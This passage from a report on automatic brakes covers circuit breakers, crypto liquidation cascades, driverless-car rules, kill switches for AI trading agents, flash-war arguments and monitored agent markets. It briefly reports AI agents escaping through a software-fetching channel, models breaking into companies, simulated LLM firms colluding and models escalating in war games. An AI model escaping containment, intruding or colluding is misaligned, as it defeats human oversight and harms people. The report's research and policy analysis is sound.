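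The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and to block orders that exceed them, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule was in force when Knight's router sent out its orders without such a check. A cap on the size of each order is not enough, because a program limited to 5,000 shares an order can still send a thousand orders for 100 shares each. Even a well-designed limit will pass an order that the customer wants but the market cannot absorb, and it cannot account for other firms selling at the same time.

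A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm with everything it has already bought. It also withdraws the firm's offers to trade. One dealer's withdrawal is harmless, but if most dealers switch off in response to the same alarming price, sellers are left with few buyers.

Price bands for single shares came into use in 2013 and 2014. The band surrounds a reference price, the average price of the previous five minutes' trades, according to the SEC staff paper *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). For most large companies, it extends 5 per cent either way. If the best remaining offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange where the share is listed pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

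The reference price follows the market, so a share that falls steadily can stay inside the band. If trades are evenly spaced, a five-minute average lags the current price by about two and a half minutes. A share falling by 1.5 per cent a minute would stay within 5 per cent of its reference price, and could lose more than a third of its value in half an hour without a pause. The designers accepted this because they wanted to stop sudden jumps and let prices respond to real news.

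Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return after a pause to the band that had applied before it. This suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of orders, as intended. But they found no reduction in erroneous trades compared with the simpler pauses that the bands had replaced. The evidence on errors is indirect, because they had to count all cancelled trades, whatever the reason.

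Market-wide circuit breakers date from 1988, the year after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, describes how regulators and exchanges have repeatedly adjusted the thresholds. In 1997 a fall of 4.5 per cent halted trading. Almost everyone considered this too sensitive, so the first threshold was raised to 10 per cent. The market did not fall that far in the flash crash of 2010, although a five-second pause on the futures exchange did take effect. Under the rules in place since 2012, falls of 7 and 13 per cent each halt trading for 15 minutes, unless they come at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

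These halts cannot help when the trouble is in a few shares and hardly moves the index. The coordinated rules also do not apply before the market opens or in the evening, as the trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* points out, even though futures trade through most of the night.

Cancelling trades is the last resort. It returns the money but does not reverse what other traders did after seeing the wrong price, and it can hurt traders who helped by buying as prices fell. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $35 during a crash, when their usual price is $100, and sells them for $90 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold shares they do not own and must buy them back at the market price. A trader who expects this may not buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

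### A thousand halts in one morning

American shares opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015, after falls in markets abroad. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the main findings of the SEC staff's study of that day. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

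The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent. The index took each share's price from the exchange where it was listed. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its companies in the index, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. If half of an index by value has opened 8 per cent lower and the other half still has Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of only 4 per cent. Nobody had supplied false data, but the careful openings, themselves a safeguard, made the index used by the circuit breaker understate the fall.

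The price bands, by contrast, triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 19 per cent of exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single share) fell by 20 per cent or more. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the halts.

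Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning they often could not tell what those shares were worth, because many had not started trading and others had been halted. The halts may therefore have made the funds harder to price, which would have led to further falls and more halts.

The evidence for this loop is incomplete. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study by Gerig and Murphy for the SEC, finds that funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. It attributes the pauses to a surge in trading when dealers were offering to trade much less than usual. This explains the first halts better than the later ones, since dealers may have pulled back partly because of the halts. ICI, the American fund industry's trade body, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds.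 It had an interest in doing so, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed.

A market-wide halt may not have been better. A 15-minute halt starting at 9:35 would have given the New York Stock Exchange time to open most of the stocks that had not yet opened, so the funds could have reopened with reliable prices to follow. But it would have delayed a recovery in SPY that took only five minutes.

### Whether traders rush to sell

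The market-wide circuit breakers had their first real test since 1997 in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States.

| Date | Time of the 7 per cent halt | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

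The mechanism worked almost as intended. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds each time, including on 16 March, when most companies in the index had not yet had their opening auction. The weakness was at the Chicago futures exchange, where staff halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time.

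The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members were assessing rules they had written or traded under, and prices might have settled without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same four days. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more and trading cost more, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

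Critics worry that a circuit breaker may cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Because investors cannot sell during a halt, they may sell beforehand, which pushes the price closer to the threshold for a halt and gives others a reason to sell. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled this "magnet effect", as economists call it, and compared the model's predictions with trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicted, when the price approached a threshold, volatility rose, further falls became more likely and trading increased.

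Large falls tend to make prices volatile with or without a threshold, so this pattern is only moderate evidence of a magnet effect. Other studies have found the opposite. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, whether or not traders knew exactly where it was.

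China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. It was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that it failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news. The American halt of 1997 had a similar flaw. After a 30-minute pause, a further fall of less than three percentage points closed the market for the day, and the working group thinks selling may have increased because that second threshold was so close.

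Differences between the halts can explain part of the conflict between these results. In the model, investors sell early because they fear being stuck with their shares. They lose little if they miss a few minutes of trading in one share, but can lose a great deal if they miss the rest of the day during a panic. The magnet effect should therefore be strong where a threshold is close and triggers a long closure, and weak in Clapham's data. The American threshold of 20 per cent also ends the trading day, but prices have never come close enough to test it.

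Hui Chen, one of the model's designers, advises regulators to let normally volatile markets fall further before a halt, and to look for direct signs that trading is breaking down. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, the halts were unnecessary, but an hour of lost trading over ten days was a fairly small loss in return for protection against a crash like that of 2010.

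### Forced sales in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges in different countries, with no halt that covers them all. On 10 October 2025, after the United States threatened China with 100 per cent tariffs, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025).

Most of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) explains how forced closures work. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000. A 10 per cent fall in the price would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position earlier, for example after a 9 per cent fall. If the price drops 12 per cent at once, the exchange sells too late and the trader's account is $200 short. Some exchanges let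 traders take positions worth 125 times their deposit, so a fall of 0.8 per cent wipes out the deposit.

Each forced sale lowers the price and can push another account to its limit. If a dollar of forced selling causes more than a dollar of further forced selling, the cascade grows, as the booksellers' prices did, until no vulnerable accounts are left or enough buyers step in.

When losses exceed both the traders' deposits and the exchange's insurance fund, the exchange closes the positions of traders who are winning. This practice, called auto-deleveraging, keeps the exchange solvent but can leave careful traders unprotected. For example, someone who owns $1 million of a coin may hold a futures position that gains when the coin falls. If the exchange closes that position and the coin falls another 10 per cent, the trader loses $100,000 with no gain to offset it.

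Hyperliquid, one of the larger exchanges, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies three waves in the busiest five minutes. The first mainly affected smaller coins, and the third, more than twice as large, affected Bitcoin, Ether and other major ones. Chitra estimates that the exchange's formula took $45 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than was needed to cover the losses. This automatic brake protected the exchange but did nothing to bring back buyers.

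The law firm Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* argues that the lack of uniform halts often makes such crashes worse. A common halt would have given traders time to deposit more money and buyers time to arrive. But it would need agreement among exchanges regulated by different governments or by none, and a halt on only one exchange could send the selling elsewhere, as probably happened with sterling in 2016. Trading may also resume at prices far below where it stopped, leaving accounts with even larger shortfalls. Limits on borrowing would be more dependable because they apply before the crash. A trader who had to deposit $2,000 for the same $10,000 position would still have $800 left after a 12 per cent fall.

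### Brakes on driverless cars

A regulator of driverless cars usually has more time to act than a stock exchange, but it has no single number like the S&P 500 that it can use to decide when to act. It requires permits before the cars carry the public and reports while they operate, and it issues orders when something goes wrong.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test its self-driving cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV. For heavy lorries, each stage is 500,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and its operations are safe. The mileage test can miss rarer faults. A fault that appears once in 100,000 miles on average has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 50,000.

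Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a car in service breaks a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports a 24-hour limit for serious incidents. Waymo's cars drive 3.5 million miles a week across the country, or about 1.5 million in 72 hours, so a notice may be too slow to stop a fault they all share.

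Companies must report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, as well as crashes. These reports should reveal problems like those during the San Francisco blackout, most of which would not appear in crash figures. They might not reveal a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane.

Federal recalls apply nationwide and can fix every car. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles over a software defect that had led to several minor crashes, the Los Angeles Times reports. But a recall does not by itself take cars off the road while engineers write the fix, and it helps only if they have found the right fault. The state's DMV can restrict the cars without knowing the cause, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

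Once local officials declare an emergency zone, an autonomous vehicle company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Police and firefighters must also be able to reach the company within 30 seconds and to move a car by hand. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

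This power is the closest street equivalent of a market-wide circuit breaker, with the advantage that a person at the scene can use it for an event no designer foresaw. However, the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, and the cars may take much longer to leave. In the blackout, some could not have left because they were waiting for an answer or stuck behind other cars. Firefighters who need a clear street may still have to push the last few out of the way.

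### A switch for trading agents

Central banks now have to work out which brakes would suit AI agents. In June 2026 Breeden said that relying on a human to approve every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic" and that the Bank of England's rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

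She argues that agents will work at a scale and speed that people cannot match. Ordinary programs already do so in the fastest markets. A person needs at least a fifth of a second to react, which is 20,000 times the margin that decides a typical race. A shopper could approve each purchase, but would then lose much of the convenience of asking an agent to refill the fridge.

Breeden raised market-wide kill switches as an idea to investigate. They would limit or stop everyone's trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested that supervisors might use a "digital twin", a simulation of the financial system, to look for dangerous interactions in advance.

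Existing circuit breakers would stop agents along with everyone else once prices fell far enough. A switch that shut off only faulty models could act earlier and let other traders continue, but supervisors would need to know which model produced each order. Exchanges can identify the firm behind an order, but not necessarily the model.

Stopping only the agents could also make a crash worse. Suppose traders want to sell 100 million shares and buy 80 million, and agents account for 50 million of the sales and 60 million of the purchases. Removing the agents leaves 50 million shares for sale and buyers for only 20 million, so demand falls from 80% of supply to 40%. Unless supervisors can tell that the agents are mostly selling, halting everyone is safer.

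A general halt would work much less well for payments, because people need to buy food and pay rent during a market panic. Breeden said regulators and industry would have to settle how customers authorise an agent to make several transactions, and who pays when one goes wrong. A spending limit would give customers some control without requiring them to approve each payment. If the limit were £200 a week and a dishonest shop deceived the agent, the customer could lose at most £200 a week until they checked the account.

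## How far the lessons carry over to other autonomous systems

A market-wide trading halt works because every exchange has to obey it. Outside finance, many autonomous systems and their rivals are under no common authority. Writers on these systems often start from the flash crash of 2010, arguing that if rival trading programs can produce a crash that nobody intended, other rival systems can produce unintended disasters too.

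### The flash war

Scharre applied the argument to weapons in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He warned that militaries want more autonomy because fast reactions win battles, and that accidents could then make a conflict escalate beyond human control. In what he called a "flash war", each side's machines would react to the other's, and the fighting could spread before any commander understood why.

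In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) explains why armies might give up control they would rather keep. When one country automates its decisions, its rivals must do the same or react more slowly. Both may end up no safer than before, with forces that act faster than political leaders can decide to stop a war. He doesn't think this amounts to an arms race, since AI research took only about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget in 2020. But haste can still be deadly. The makers of the V-22, a military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

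The main weakness of the comparison, as Scharre acknowledges, is that war has no regulator to call "time out", so militaries will have to build their own fail-safes.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a circuit breaker for battlefields. An "escalation metric" would combine factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons. If it rose too quickly, all sides' autonomous weapons would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued. International treaties would require every country to build the circuit breaker into its systems.

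The three concede that an aggressor might stay below the threshold. If the breaker stops any force that grows by more than 20 per cent in an hour, an attacker who adds 15 per cent an hour never triggers it and doubles the force in five hours. Price bands for shares have the same gap, but a slow fall in a share price may reflect real news, whereas an invasion needs stopping even if it is slow. A pause also favours whoever has just captured something. And each country would have to trust that its enemy's breaker worked, because a country that secretly disabled its own could keep firing while the other side's weapons stood idle.

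A military can limit its own weapons without anyone else's agreement. If an air-defence battery may fire only twice before a person has to renew its permission, a software error can cause it to shoot down at most two friendly aircraft. The limit also slows the battery's defence against a large real attack.

Some experimental evidence suggests that machines might escalate conflicts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes simulations in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available. These were older models in a game with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would advise a real commander. Hammond and colleagues add that a sufficiently robust AI system might avoid some of the errors of judgment that people make in a crisis.

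### Comparing the settings

| Feature | Trading | Driving | Language-model agents | War between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Microseconds to minutes | Seconds | Seconds to days | Seconds to years |
| Reversing harm | Often possible with money | Impossible for injuries | Possible for a payment, not for leaked data | Mostly impossible |
| Common referee | Exchanges and regulators | Police and regulators | Only within a company or platform | None that can enforce a halt |
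| Shared rules | Detailed | Detailed | Few | Some, which an enemy may break |
| Knowledge of the other side | Visible orders, secret programs | Visible movements, mostly shared aims | Often not even an identity | Deliberately hidden |
| Practice | Every working day | Every day | Every day, but with changing models | Rare |

The analogy with trading is strongest where seconds matter, as when a ship has to shoot down an incoming missile. It is much weaker for an invasion, which gives leaders time to call each other. Language-model agents are usually slower than trading programs, and the Claude models that broke into real companies took many hours to do so.

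Whether an error can be reversed probably matters more than how fast the system acts. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash, and prices had mostly recovered within half an hour. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and the country it hits may retaliate, so one error can lead to another. Driving resembles war in that injuries can't be undone, but a crash does not provoke retaliation.

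Trading and driving have referees, war has none, and language-model agents fall in between. OpenAI can halt its own models within 35 seconds but can't halt another company's. A referee with only partial control may even do harm, as the futures exchange perhaps did in 2016 when it paused sterling trading while most of the market stayed open.

Shared rules help most when everyone wants to be understood. Most drivers signal because they want others to know where they are going, whereas traders hide their programs and armies hide almost everything. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre points out that asking would have been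 useless, since the United States would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one. An agent on the internet has a similar problem trusting a stranger's assurances, though usually with much less at stake.

Operators also have few chances to learn in war, whereas Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system fired in 11 engagements and shot down friendly aircraft in two of them, killing three people. That record is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

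Exercises can make up for some of this, if someone acts on the results. In the first of the Patriot accidents, the system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, as it had in many training exercises. A Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Because the problem was already known, the accident was not a "normal accident" by Perrow's stricter definition.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

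Scharre's argument relies on Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others disagreed. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, and became known as the high-reliability school. They attributed these safety records to technical expertise, a habit of learning from small failures, and front-line workers with the authority to act.

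Perrow relied mainly on detailed accounts of accidents, while the high-reliability school mainly studied organisations that had avoided them. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used near-misses with American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories, and sided largely with Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reply in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that one can read the same near-misses as proof of either luck or good defences.

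The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation cannot settle the matter either. After 60 years without one, the formula used earlier for Waymo's cars gives 95 per cent confidence only that such detonations happen less than once every 20 years on average.

Leveson and colleagues criticise both schools. Perrow ranked aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, but airlines have very few accidents. He ranked mining much lower, though it has a long record of deaths. He also treated all systems in an industry as equally complex and tightly coupled, although engineers can often choose a looser design. Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

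The high-reliability school chose its organisations because they were safe, so it could not tell whether the practices it admired made them safe. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could wait for better weather. Both also used technology that changed slowly and that their staff understood almost completely. Few of these conditions hold for a trading firm with new rivals or a robotaxi company that keeps replacing its software.

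Letting anyone stop an operation is safer in some settings than in others. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing, because the aircraft can fly round and try again. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may come dangerously close to another plane taking off. Similarly, a trading firm can safely let many people switch off a program that holds no large positions, but stopping a driverless car may leave it in the path of an ambulance.

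Leveson and colleagues also argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal burst of signal noise when they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. The booksellers' pricing programs also did exactly what their owners had told them to do.

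Leveson's view that risk depends on the particular design fits most of the cases in this report better than Perrow's pessimism does. Knight Capital and Citigroup both lacked simple checks that would have prevented most of their losses. But Leveson assumes that somebody can redesign the whole system, and when rival firms' programs interact, each firm controls only its own.

### Markets built for agents

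Some AI researchers want to design the environments where agents interact. Hammond and colleagues use the flash crash as an example of how programs that adapt to each other can become unstable. They suggest enforced pauses, limits on how many agents may interact, and rules against updating many models at once. They acknowledge that research on these dynamics had mostly used small, abstract games. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that AI agents could exploit such a crash more flexibly than trading algorithms did, or start one on purpose.

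The most detailed plan, Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), proposes markets in which agents can reach the internet and real money only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and put down a deposit that it would lose if it caused harm. Circuit breakers would first slow or charge a hyperactive agent, and would pause the whole market only if that failed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that such limits have to be in place beforehand because people will often be unable to supervise agents as they act.

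Such a market would give agents the referee that war lacks, as long as they stayed inside it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel out is a possible leak. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a channel meant only for fetching software.

They also suggest a small tax on each interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a shopper's agent would pay five cents for 50 messages and a spammer would pay $1,000 for a million. But Sarao made roughly $2,350 from each of the large orders he placed by hand, so a tax low enough for shoppers may not deter a profitable manipulator.

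Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes to find out which designs work. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested some similar limits in simulations where pairs of language models ran competing firms. The models often divided the market between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without rules, but in only 5.6 per cent when a program watched the market and imposed published penalties. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. The penalties worked in a market where the program could see every result, which a real regulator often cannot do.

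Instructions also had limited effect in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), in which five firms run by the same model sold identical goods for a simulated year. When each customer compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after undercutting each other, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Telling firms to keep their prices above cost helped in easier markets, but when customers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent failed even with every firm given that instruction, whichever model ran them. A small model trained specifically for these markets did better overall than the leading models tested.

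Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested safeguards for trading agents. A single fake headline crashed their simulated market in every run with 400 agents, because the agents all sold everything at once. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to individual shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Automatic halts and loss limits prevented the crashes when they operated outside the language model, so that no agent had to decide to stop. None of the seven published trading designs whose code they examined enforced such loss limits.

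*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from another simulation, in which prices moved closer to an asset's fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The two findings are compatible because agents that process information alike will trade alike, correcting a price if their information is right and crashing it if the information is false.

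It is still unclear how alike real agents are. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between their errors. In the earlier example of 100 firms trading $1 million each, the same correlation between trades would raise the typical net trade from $10 million to about $83 million. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people did. None of the studies it reviewed had measured herding among agents trading in a live market.
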